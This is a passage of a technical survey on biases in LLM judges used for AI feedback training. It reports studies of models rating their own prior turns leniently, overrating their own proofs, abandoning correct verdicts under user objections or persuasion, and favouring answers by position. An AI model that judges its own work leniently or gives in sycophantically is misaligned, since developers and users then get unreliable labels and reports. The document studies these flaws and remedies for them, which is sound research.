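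Activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B give some evidence about the mechanism. Tsui recorded them at the last token of an error and calculated the average difference between errors in the model's own turn and errors in a user's message, which Tsui calls a conversational-role direction. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors, whereas a random change of the same size generally had little effect. The role marker and the position in the conversation always changed together, so the result can't show that the direction represents authorship.

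### Does a fresh context help?

If the problem arises because the text is in the model's own turn, moving it into a new conversation should help. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) provides some support for this. In a question-answering task, Qwen3-14B was given evidence that conflicted with reasoning already in its turn. When the model continued from that reasoning, its answer followed the reasoning in 72.2% of conflicts. The rate was almost the same, 73.6%, when the model was told to check the reasoning against the evidence.

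Asking for the answer in a separate call worked better, and the model followed the evidence in 60.1% of conflicts. A new reasoning call that presented the old reasoning as possibly outdated notes raised this to 86.6%. The second method also added a warning and a new round of reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new context alone. Even so, the checking instruction failed, which suggests that developers may not be able to fix a follow-up judge with a stricter prompt.

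Two studies of reviewing give less encouraging results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review with the full conversation history. A second review with the history scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh one.

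These results provide little evidence about the assistant turn specifically. Song ran every review through a tool that starts a new session, so the history was presumably pasted into the reviews that needed it. Song also discarded one run of the single review with history because its records couldn't be verified. The fresh session's advantage would have been significant if that run had been included.

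Guey and Bougault's main experiment used drafts that models had actually written. Each draft broke an instruction, such as one to use only capital letters, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time in its original conversation, while a different model, seeing the draft in a new conversation, rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts.

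This is evidence against a large bias in every kind of judgment, but it doesn't contradict the code ratings. The model in the new conversation came from a different family than the model that wrote the text, so the comparison mixes the effect of format with differences in strictness. Rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% for the outside models and from 13.7% to 17.5% for the models that wrote the text. It is also much easier to check whether text is in capital letters than whether a patch works.

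### How this differs from self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text from other sources. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of GPT-4 and two weaker models, found that all three favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Human-written summaries were also the easiest for them to tell apart from their own.

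Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over other texts shown in the same format, whereas self-attribution bias is a change in its rating of a single text when that text moves between the model's own turn and a user's message. A judge with self-preference might favour its own response even when both candidates are in a user's message without names. Opening a fresh context therefore doesn't remove self-preference, but using another model as the judge might.

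Self-preference is also easier to confuse with ordinary mistakes. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it looks right, and might vote for another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges did each over 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. A design that moves the same answer between formats avoids this problem because the judge's ability to solve the task is the same in both.

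### Training set-ups that use the model's own turn

Constitutional AI uses both arrangements. In its first stage, Bai and colleagues had a model answer a harmful request, then told it in the same conversation to criticise its answer and then to rewrite it. This is close to the previous-turn format. They trained the next model on the rewritten answers. The preference labels came from the second stage, where the judge saw the responses in a fresh prompt.

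Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so they weren't obviously lenient. The instruction may have caused this by asking for specific ways in which the answer was harmful, which assumed that it was. A neutral request for a rating makes it easier for the model to approve its answer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used the same-turn format to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. When they asked an earlier version to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier had its own training, so greater skill could explain some of that gap. The researchers then rewarded accurate self-assessment. With s as the verifier's score for the proof, s′ as the model's own score and m as the quality of its written assessment, all from 0 to 1,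 the reward for a correctly formatted reply is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

A model that writes a worthless proof (s = 0) and rates it perfect (s′ = 1) gets a reward of 0. If it admits the failure and explains it well, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model can't raise its reward by overrating its proof, because the verifier's score determines which self-ratings count as accurate. After training, the proofs the model rated highest were substantially better than its average proof.

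In a method called confessions, developers ask a model to report its own failures after it has answered. A commenter on the LessWrong post who works on confessions says the method also uses the previous-turn format. Follow-up questions like these take little extra compute, because the system can reuse its stored computations for the conversation instead of processing the whole text again.

Most AI feedback pipelines send the response to the judge in a separate call, so it doesn't appear in the judge's own turn. They can do this even if the judge and the policy are the same model. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the policy compares pairs of the policy's reasoning paths, and each path's average result becomes part of its reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also includes experiments in which the judge and the policy start from the same base model. A separate call should prevent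 most self-attribution bias, but the judge may still prefer text that resembles its own.

The bias is harder to predict for the NVIDIA reward model that reads a response in an assistant turn, followed by a yes-or-no question. This is the previous-turn format, but the response normally comes from a different model. The code results therefore suggest that the bias should be small, though the results for prewritten actions suggest that it may not be zero. The risk of bias would be greater if the reward model and the policy came from the same base model and wrote similar text.

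Khullar and colleagues warn against testing a follow-up judge only on a fixed set of outputs from elsewhere. In the code experiment, such a test would have shown an AUC of 0.99 in the previous-turn format, but the judge's AUC would have been 0.92 on the outputs it had to rate in use. A developer can check for this problem by having the judge rate the current policy's outputs in both formats and comparing the two ratings of each output.

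## A rival answer shown as a user's objection or side by side

After a model answers a question, it may see a conflicting answer as the user's next message, or see both answers together in a new prompt and have to choose which is right. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models the same pairs of answers in both formats. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came as an objection and 43.6% of the time when it appeared beside their own.

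### Pairs with one right answer

The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, with 300 taken from each. Every model answered all of them, writing out its reasoning first. For each model, Kim and Khashabi then found questions on which another model had chosen a different option, paired the two answers, and kept the same rival answer for all later tests.

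Kim and Khashabi aimed for pairs in which the tested model was right about half the time, because random pairing would mostly have matched a strong model's right answers with weaker models' mistakes. Every pair contains exactly one right answer, since they used only correct rival answers when the tested model was wrong, and any rival answer that disagreed with a right one had to be wrong. Six models were right in half of their pairs, GPT-4o mini in 46% and GPT-4.1 nano in 40%. Each model had between about 330 and 590 pairs.

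In the objection format, the model's first answer stays in its own turn, and the user's next message contains the rival's full reasoning. For the side-by-side format, Kim and Khashabi opened a new conversation and put the question and both answers in one message. They labeled the answers "First Response" and "Second Response" and didn't tell the model that it had written one of them.

### When adopting the rival is a mistake

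Adopting the rival more often isn't an error in itself, because the rival was right in about half of the pairs. A model that always recognised the right answer would adopt about half of the rivals, and both averages are within ten points of that.

Kim and Khashabi therefore also report a correction rate, which separates right rivals from wrong ones:

correction rate = P(adopts the rival | first answer wrong) − P(adopts the rival | first answer right).

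The correction rate is the percentage of correct rival answers a model adopts minus the percentage of wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 100 points, while a model that accepts every rival or never changes its answer scores 0. When the rival was shown as a user's objection, the models adopted 66.4% of the correct rivals and 45.2% of the wrong ones, for a correction rate of 21.1 points (calculated before rounding). When the two answers were shown side by side, the models adopted about 55.7% and 31.1%, for a correction rate of 24.6 points.

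Kim and Khashabi call the 24.6 a net gain in accuracy, but the actual gain is about half as large. If a share p of the first answers is right, and the model never picks a third option, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × (share of right rivals adopted) − p × (share of wrong rivals adopted).

When p is one half, accuracy rises by 12.3 points if the rival answer is shown side by side and by 10.6 points if it is shown as a user's objection. The models end up right about 62% and 61% of the time, respectively, so the two formats are much closer in accuracy than in how often the models switch.

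The even split is specific to this experiment, and a different split would change the result. If the first answer were right in 80% of disagreements and the adoption rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall by about 14 points in the side-by-side format and 23 points after an objection, so the model would do better to keep its first answer in both formats. A strong judge facing weaker rivals would therefore lose more accuracy from the objection format than the averages suggest.

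The results for individual models are more varied. The correction rates below are calculated from the adoption rates for right and wrong rivals.

| Model | Rival adopted, objection | Rival adopted, side by side | Correction rate, objection | Correction rate, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 27.3 | 23.4 |
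| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 22.4 | 35.8 |

Seven models adopted the rival answer more often when it was presented as a user's objection than when the two answers were shown side by side, although DeepSeek-V3's difference of 4.8 points is not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, adopting both right and wrong rivals more often when the answers were side by side.

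The side-by-side format's higher correction rate comes entirely from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout, which gain 15.0 and 13.4 points. The average difference for the other six models is close to zero. The format changed how readily these six switched but had little effect on how well they chose. Rabbani and colleagues measured a shift towards "yes" that followed the same pattern.

### Other differences between the two prompts

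Kim and Khashabi attribute the higher adoption rate to the conversational format, but their prompts also give different instructions. The side-by-side prompt tells the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering. The objection prompt tells it to assess the rival's reasoning and then reply with only a letter. A model that follows this instruction can't work through the comparison in writing, which may explain some of its extra mistakes.

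The objection is also mild, since the user presents the rival's reasoning for assessment and doesn't claim to believe it. Kim and Khashabi tried five other versions of the user's message, and the average adoption rate ranged from 24.1% to 84.5%. The versions at the two extremes both gave the rival's letter without any reasoning, so the wording and the requested form of reply made a difference of 60 points, almost five times the difference between the objection and side-by-side formats. The correction rates for these two versions were 15.2 and 17.1, so the models chose about equally well under both even though they switched far more often under one.

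The quality of the arguments had some effect on whether the models switched. For 319 of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the quality of both lines of reasoning on a 25-point scale. The rival's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher on average when the model had adopted it and 2.58 points lower when the model had rejected it. Individual pairs varied by about seven points around these averages, so quality as measured here explains only a small part of the switching.

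The side-by-side prompt seems to list the model's own answer first every time, and Kim and Khashabi report no test with the order reversed. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so some of the 43.6% may reflect a preference for or against whichever response comes second. The rival answer also comes second in the objection format, but a position preference may not be equally strong there.

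Leniency towards text in the model's own turn should have made the objection format less favourable to the rival answer, so something else must have outweighed it in seven of the eight models. Kumaran and colleagues found one possible reason. Judged against Bayes' rule, models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, relative to advice that agreed with it. Whether this outweighs a model's commitment to its first answer may depend on the model and on how much argument comes with the contradiction.

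An objection can also sway a model that hasn't answered yet. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) compared objections made after a model's answer with objections included in the original question. The early objections led to more agreement with the user, at 61.75%, according to a summary by the United Nations University. This suggests that the user's message itself is a cause, since there was no earlier answer to dispute.

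To isolate the effect of dividing the answers into turns, an experimenter would need to use the same instruction in both formats, allow the same amount of reasoning, and show the side-by-side answers in both orders. A third format could put the model's first answer and the rival answer in one user message and say that the user favours the rival. If the model then adopted the rival answer as often as it does in the objection format, the user's apparent opinion would be the cause, and the division into turns would matter little.

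### Challenging a judge after its verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) challenged judges that had already chosen between two responses. This is closer to how AI feedback labels are produced than Kim and Khashabi's setup, in which models defended answers to exam questions. The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both run at temperature 0, and the 100 pairs of responses came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of chatbot quality.

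Repeating the identical prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, or 1%. A neutral follow-up message asking the judge to reconsider changed none. When the follow-up argued for the response that the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed on average over three kinds of challenge, and 74% with the most effective kind. The neutral follow-up also added a turn, so the reversals evidently came from the content of the challenge and not from the extra turn alone.

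Every challenge in this test opposed the judge's first verdict, and the judge had only two options, so every reversal agreed with the challenger. The 49% therefore doesn't show whether judges adopt the challenger's preference or switch whenever someone questions them.

Dutta and Moharir separated these possibilities by assigning the challenger's side independently of the first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the response the judge had already chosen. The share of changed verdicts fell to 19.4%. Some fall would be expected even if the judge gave way only to opposition, because it would face opposition half as often and its rate would drop from 49% to about 25%.

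All of that judge's reversals would still have moved towards the challenger's side, but the actual reversals went in both directions. After the challenge, the verdicts matched the challenger's side 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral follow-up, so Dutta and Moharir find no net steering. The reported rates imply that, of the 116 reversals in this test, roughly 53 moved towards the challenger's side and 63 moved away from it, so the judges were about as likely to abandon a verdict the challenger agreed with as one the challenger disagreed with.

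This control undermines the claim that a challenger can push a judge to any verdict the challenger wants. It fits better with a judge that treats any challenge as a sign that it made a mistake.

But the two tests' results don't match under what should be the same conditions. When the challenge opposed the verdict, 49% of verdicts changed in the first test but, by the same calculation, only about 18% changed in the second. The tests probably differed in something besides the choice of side, and Dutta and Moharir don't explain the gap. Both figures come from two related judges and 100 pairs, so neither is a good estimate for judges in general.

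The challenges in the first test also made the verdicts worse. Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and the judges initially agreed with them 68% of the time. The judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with humans and 45% of those that agreed. The correction rate is therefore positive, at 9 points, but about twice as many verdicts had agreed with humans as had disagreed. The formula above gives a change of 0.32 × 54 − 0.68 × 45, or about −13 points, and 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference. In the second test, the most damaging kind of challenge reduced agreement with humans only from 63.7% to 60.5%, and the other two kinds did not reduce it.

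### Nine judges and fourteen tasks

Researchers at Meta ran a broader test with newer models in *Jagged Judges* (2026). Nine judges rated material for safety, toxicity, signs of AI authorship, and hedging or refusal in answers about politics. They used both a two-way scale, such as safe or unsafe, and a scale from 1 to 5, which made 14 tasks. Each judge then faced up to ten turns of challenges to its first verdict, either from fixed scripts or from another model that adapted its arguments. On the 1 to 5 scale, a verdict counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

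The table compares identical reruns at temperature 0, where the judge allowed that setting, with the average over six kinds of challenge.

| Judge | Reasoning switched on | Changed on rerun | Changed under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | Yes | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | No | 3.1% | 35.4% |
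| GPT-5.4 | No | 3.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 1.1% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | No | 4.6% | 57.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge on reruns but one of the most likely to change its judgment when challenged, so a developer can't use a rerun test to find out how a judge handles disagreement. The three judges that reasoned before answering changed their judgments least often when challenged. Most comparisons between judges with and without reasoning are also between different model families, but Grok-4.1 changed its judgment about half as often with reasoning as without it. This adds to the suspicion that Kim and Khashabi's results were affected by their side-by-side prompt, which gave judges room for analysis.

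The researchers summarise the spread as 25% to 71% for fixed challenges and 62% to 91% for the adaptive persuader. These ranges match the averages for each task across all nine judges, but the 25% to 71% range matches only the two-way tasks under the most effective script. Under that script, the rate was lowest for toxicity and highest for detecting AI-written text, where a judge has only stylistic clues.

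The persuader's range is also higher than the rate for a single conversation, because a verdict counts as changed if any one of three persuader models succeeded. After ten turns, the average rate was 54.5% on the two-way scale and 44.5% on the longer one, apparently with each persuader counted separately. After one challenge of any kind, the averages ranged from 14.0% to 32.3% on the two-way scale and from 0.5% to 22.0% on the longer one.

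The researchers chose difficult items. When they repeated one safety task with a random sample, the rates for the five fixed procedures fell from 17.9–29.0% to 12.4–19.6%, while the persuader's rate hardly changed (69.7% and 70.3%). A brief challenge would therefore probably have a smaller effect on ordinary training data than in the main results, although this check covers only one task.

On the datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under fixed challenges moved away from the right answer, as did 70% under the persuader. The researchers call these changes "corrupting" and changes toward the right answer "corrective". Corrective changes were a statistically significant majority in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge.

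Most of a judge's changes can be corrupting even when it chooses which verdicts to change better than at random. If a judge is right 80% of the time at first and changes its verdicts at random, 80% of the changes will be corrupting. If only 60% are corrupting, its wrong verdicts changed about 2.7 times as often as its right ones. Such a judge has some ability to recognise its mistakes, as Kim and Khashabi's models did, but loses accuracy because it had few mistakes to correct.

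The rating scale also affected the direction of the changes. On the two-way scale, changes tended to be towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while on the longer scale they tended to be towards more permissive scores. The researchers suggest that a judge can move gradually through intermediate scores on the longer scale but has to reverse its verdict on the two-way scale. They haven't tested this explanation.

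### Where training labels are exposed

Most AI feedback labels come from a single prompt, and nobody replies to the judge's verdict. *Jagged Judges* also describes most current judges as one-shot classifiers that probably never face an objection. For these labels, variation between reruns is a more relevant measure of stability than the 49% or the persuader's results.

Presentation is more likely to affect labels when the rated transcript contains a disagreement. Suppose an assistant correctly says that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, the user objects, and the policy writes two replies, one that keeps the answer and one that gives in. A judge reads the objection before comparing the replies. If the objection makes the judge more inclined to accept the user's claim, the judge will label the reply that gives in as better.

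None of the three experiments tests this directly, because in all three the objection concerns the tested model's own answer or verdict. In the transcript, the objection concerns another model's answer, and the judge has no earlier position to defend or abandon.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to the case of an outside judge. Four judges read the same 300 conversations, in which simulated users tried to draw out a model's opinions, and decided whether the model agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Any two judges gave different verdicts on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly borderline cases. The researchers found no systematic bias in any one judge. But because all four read the same transcripts, an objection that swayed them all in the same direction would not show up as disagreement. A direct test would have a judge rate the same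 reply after an objection and after a neutral question containing the same argument.

Debate-style judging is more closely related to Kim and Khashabi's experiment. In some of these methods, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers until they agree. If the final answer is used as a label, each model has seen the rival answers in later turns, much as in the objection format. A developer can instead copy the competing arguments into a new prompt and ask for one verdict, as Kim and Khashabi advise users to do when they want to challenge a model. By their figures, this would greatly improve how well Llama-3.3-70B chooses but make almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

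A labelling process that lets a second model contest verdicts would have the weakness that Dutta and Moharir measured. If the second model contests every verdict, it puts the many correct ones at risk along with the few mistakes. Restricting challenges to doubtful cases would put fewer correct labels at risk, and *Jagged Judges* offers a way to find those cases. Verdicts were most likely to change under challenge on items where the nine judges initially disagreed, and the size of the initial majority predicted these changes better than reruns of a single judge did. Dutta and Moharir also found that initial disagreement predicted changes, using only two judges. Verdicts changed 75% of the time when the two had initially disagreed and 43% when they had agreed. A judge is therefore also most likely to give way to a bad argument in the doubtful cases, so the developer would need some evidence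 besides the judge's revised verdict before replacing a label.

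## Two answers shown in one order or the other

Many judges that compare two answers in one prompt favour an answer because of its position, a tendency called *position bias*. It is easier to isolate than most of the effects above, because swapping the answers changes only their order.

### The swap test

To measure position bias, a researcher asks the judge to compare answers A and B, then asks again in a new prompt with B first. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen two different answers, which a judge that goes by content would not do.

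Let f be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot both times, and s the share in which it picks the second slot both times. In all other pairs it picks the same answer twice, once from each slot. If the judge can't call a tie, the share of all its verdicts that go to the first slot is

P(first) = ½ + (f − s) / 2.

The sum f + s is the flip rate, the share of pairs where the winner changed. The difference f − s measures how far the judge leans towards one slot. A judge that answers at random has a flip rate of 50% but no lean, because f and s are equal.

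Lee and colleagues ran this test on three sizes of PaLM 2 with pairs of summaries. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Picked the same slot twice | Slot it favoured in those cases | All verdicts going to the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First (94%) | 58% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) | 41% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second (99%) | 23% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are more capable and so base their choices more on the content of the answers. That would explain why the flip rate falls as model size increases, but not why the largest model favors the opposite position from the other two.

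*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most LLM judges favoured the answer shown first. The same judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Identical answers are therefore a poor test for position bias, which may appear only when the answers differ.

### Judges in use in 2025 and 2026

*Reliability without Validity* measured how strongly 21 judges favored the answer in one position on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, with temperature 0 and built-in reasoning switched off. For nine of these judges, the table shows how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%, in percentage points.

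| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The researchers conclude that frontier and reasoning models have less position bias than small, cheap ones. The two most biased judges fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.4 had almost twice the position bias of GPT-4o, which is two years older, and six times that of its smaller version. A developer can't infer a judge's position bias from its price or release date, or detect it by rerunning the same prompt. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges tested for repeatability because it favored the same position every time.

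Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the lean, so the flip rate matters too. The median flip rate across 16 of the judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found rates of 25% to 50%.

By the formula above, the flip rate should be at least twice the distance from 50%. Llama 3.3 70B's distance was 5.7 points, so its flip rate should have been at least 11.4%, but it was 7.7%. Ties could be the reason. A judge that calls a tie in 10% of comparisons and otherwise picks each slot equally often would pick the first slot 45% of the time, which is 5 points from 50% even though the judge favors neither slot.

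*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports almost no position bias in GPT-5.2. The model ranked five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Without position bias, each slot would hold the winner 20% of the time. The shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between an answer's slot and its final rank was 0.047. The spread is small, but too wide to be explained by chance across 15,000 rankings.

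These figures also measure the average lean, and a judge that favours neither slot on average can still be sensitive to order. Sana and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for agreement on the winner across the five rankings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This implies that two rankings of the same question had different winners about 23% of the time. Some of these differences may come from the new order and some from rerunning the judge. Separating the two would require repeated rankings in the same order.

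Other recent studies found much larger effects, mostly with weaker judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in four languages, judges gave consistent verdicts after the answers were swapped in 64.8% of comparisons, chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% and chose whichever came second in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably involved a tie in one of the orders. The study dates from November 2026, but its judges include older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges chose whichever answer came first more often in English (18.9%) than in Hindi (12.3%) or Urdu (11.5%), so poor language skills alone don't explain the bias.

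*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The last figure is worse than the 50% expected from a judge that picks an answer at random.

### A 46-point swing on one benchmark

Position bias can make a judge's measured accuracy almost meaningless. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Rubric-ARM, a judge in which one model writes criteria for the prompt and a second compares two answers against them. They tested it and several other judges on six sets of answer pairs, with each set in its original order, with every pair reversed, and with randomly chosen pairs reversed.

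The table shows accuracy on one of these sets, PPE-IFEval, which tests instruction following. The last column is the gap between a judge's best and worst results on a set, averaged over all six sets.

| Judge | One order | Other order | Mixed order | Average gap, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 50.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
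| Rubric-RM | 67.2% | 70.8% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0% | 71.8% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

Reversing the order of the two answers lowers RRM-7B's accuracy from 75.8% to 29.6%, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed. When the order is mixed, its accuracy is close to chance. In the favourable order, it appears to do as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 75.0% on the same set.

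Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's stability to training the judge with the answers shown in random order. They didn't train a fixed-order version for comparison, and their results suggest that shuffling is only part of the explanation. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes criteria first, was trained to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning, and its average gap is only 1.2 points larger. Rubric-ARM samples its verdicts at temperature 1, so differences of about a point may be noise.

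Rubric-ARM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest lean in the table of current judges, so something apparently removed a strong bias. The written criteria may have helped as much as the shuffling, and the two studies used different prompts and benchmarks.

### When the order decides the verdict

A bonus for coming first, like a favourable author label, should change the verdict only when the two answers are close, so position bias should be strongest for those pairs.

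Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether judges pick the same answer in both orders, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. They paired answers from many models with those of a fixed baseline. The most consistent judges on MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the same answer in both orders for 82% of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 57%, and for only 23% on DevBench, a software development benchmark. The best judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when a prompt was repeated, even at temperature 1, so randomness explains little of the inconsistency between orders.

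The direction of the bias also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but favored the answer shown second on DevBench. However, the judges could call a tie only on DevBench, so the task alone may not explain the difference.

Consistency rose with what Shi and colleagues call the answer quality gap. For each model, they calculated a win rate w against the baseline, counting a consistent win as 1 and a tie or an inconsistent pair as ½. The gap is

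δ = |w − ½|.

Part of the relationship follows from this definition, because inconsistent pairs count as ½ and so pull w towards ½, which shrinks the gap. If the judge is consistent on a share c of the pairs, w must lie between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2, so δ can't exceed c/2. For example, a gap of 0.4 requires consistency on at least 80% of pairs.

Consistency isn't low by definition when the quality gap is small, because a judge could prefer each side in half of the pairs and still pick the same answer in either order. The low consistency that Shi and colleagues observed at small gaps is therefore evidence for their claim. A better test would measure the gap separately, for example with human ratings of each answer. Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the prompt or the answers.

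Other results suggest that a large quality gap reduces flips only if the judge recognizes it. JudgeBench pairs have an objectively correct answer, so a judge that can solve the problem can tell the two responses apart. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, where it was right about 68% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right about 96% of the time on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

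RRM-7B shows a similar pattern. Its swings of 46 and 44 points came on two sets where its mixed-order accuracy was 51% and 53%, while the gap was 8 points on a set where it scored 78%. RM-R1-7B was also close to chance on the first two sets but moved by less than 5 points. A judge that can't identify the better answer may therefore choose by position, but not every such judge does.

Two studies of GPT-4o-mini also fit this account. In Yagubyan's test, which used deliberately close pairs, the first answer won 21 of 29 majority verdicts. The other study used MT-Bench and found a lean of less than 5 points. The comparison is weak evidence because Yagubyan's test had only 29 questions.

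It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the effect of order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice questions made almost all models less sensitive to the right answer's position. Larger models were also less sensitive. But in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), leaving out the written reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference between the judgments in the two orders, even when it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so judges had more extreme reversals when they reasoned first. This fits the near-certain verdicts that Bai and colleagues got when their judge reasoned first.

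Training data probably contains many close pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues, for example, draw both answers from the same version of the policy. Benchmarks that pair answers from models of very different strength may therefore understate the problem.

### A list of scores also has an order

When a judge scores one response at a time, its prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, which makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of this list affects the score.

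Six open models were given a response and a five-point scale, and were asked to write feedback and then give a score. Each model judged each response ten times, with the scale in a different order each time. Across the ten orders, every score appeared exactly twice in each position, so a judge that went only by the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time.

| Judge, scoring summaries | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
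|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The researchers then ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by the average score over the ten orders and once by the average score over ten runs in the usual order, 1 to 5. The top-ranked response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

These figures probably overstate the effect of position bias. At temperature 0, ten runs in the usual order give nearly the same whole number each time, so two or three of the four responses may share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break such ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias towards any position in the list, yet its top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues attribute this to variation in individual scores. Comparing two single orders,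 with ties counted separately, would show more directly how often the order changes the winner.

There is better evidence that averaging over orders makes the scores more accurate. Averaging significantly raised their correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement and over five gave 87%, while averaging ten runs in the same order gave 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

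Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength, and describing the scores in a paragraph instead of a list raised it to 121%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, lowered it to 66%. Scales with three or five points generally had less bias than scales with two or nine.

When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, such as the coherence and relevance of a summary, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. It had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and changed one criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Correcting for the order of the scores would not remove this effect.

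Listing the score options in the same order for every response probably doesn't make the effect of that order cancel out, because the order should change a judge's score more easily when the judge finds two scores about equally likely. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used for direct RLAIF describes only the ends of its scale, 1 and 10, so it has no list of options to reorder.

### What each remedy does to one label

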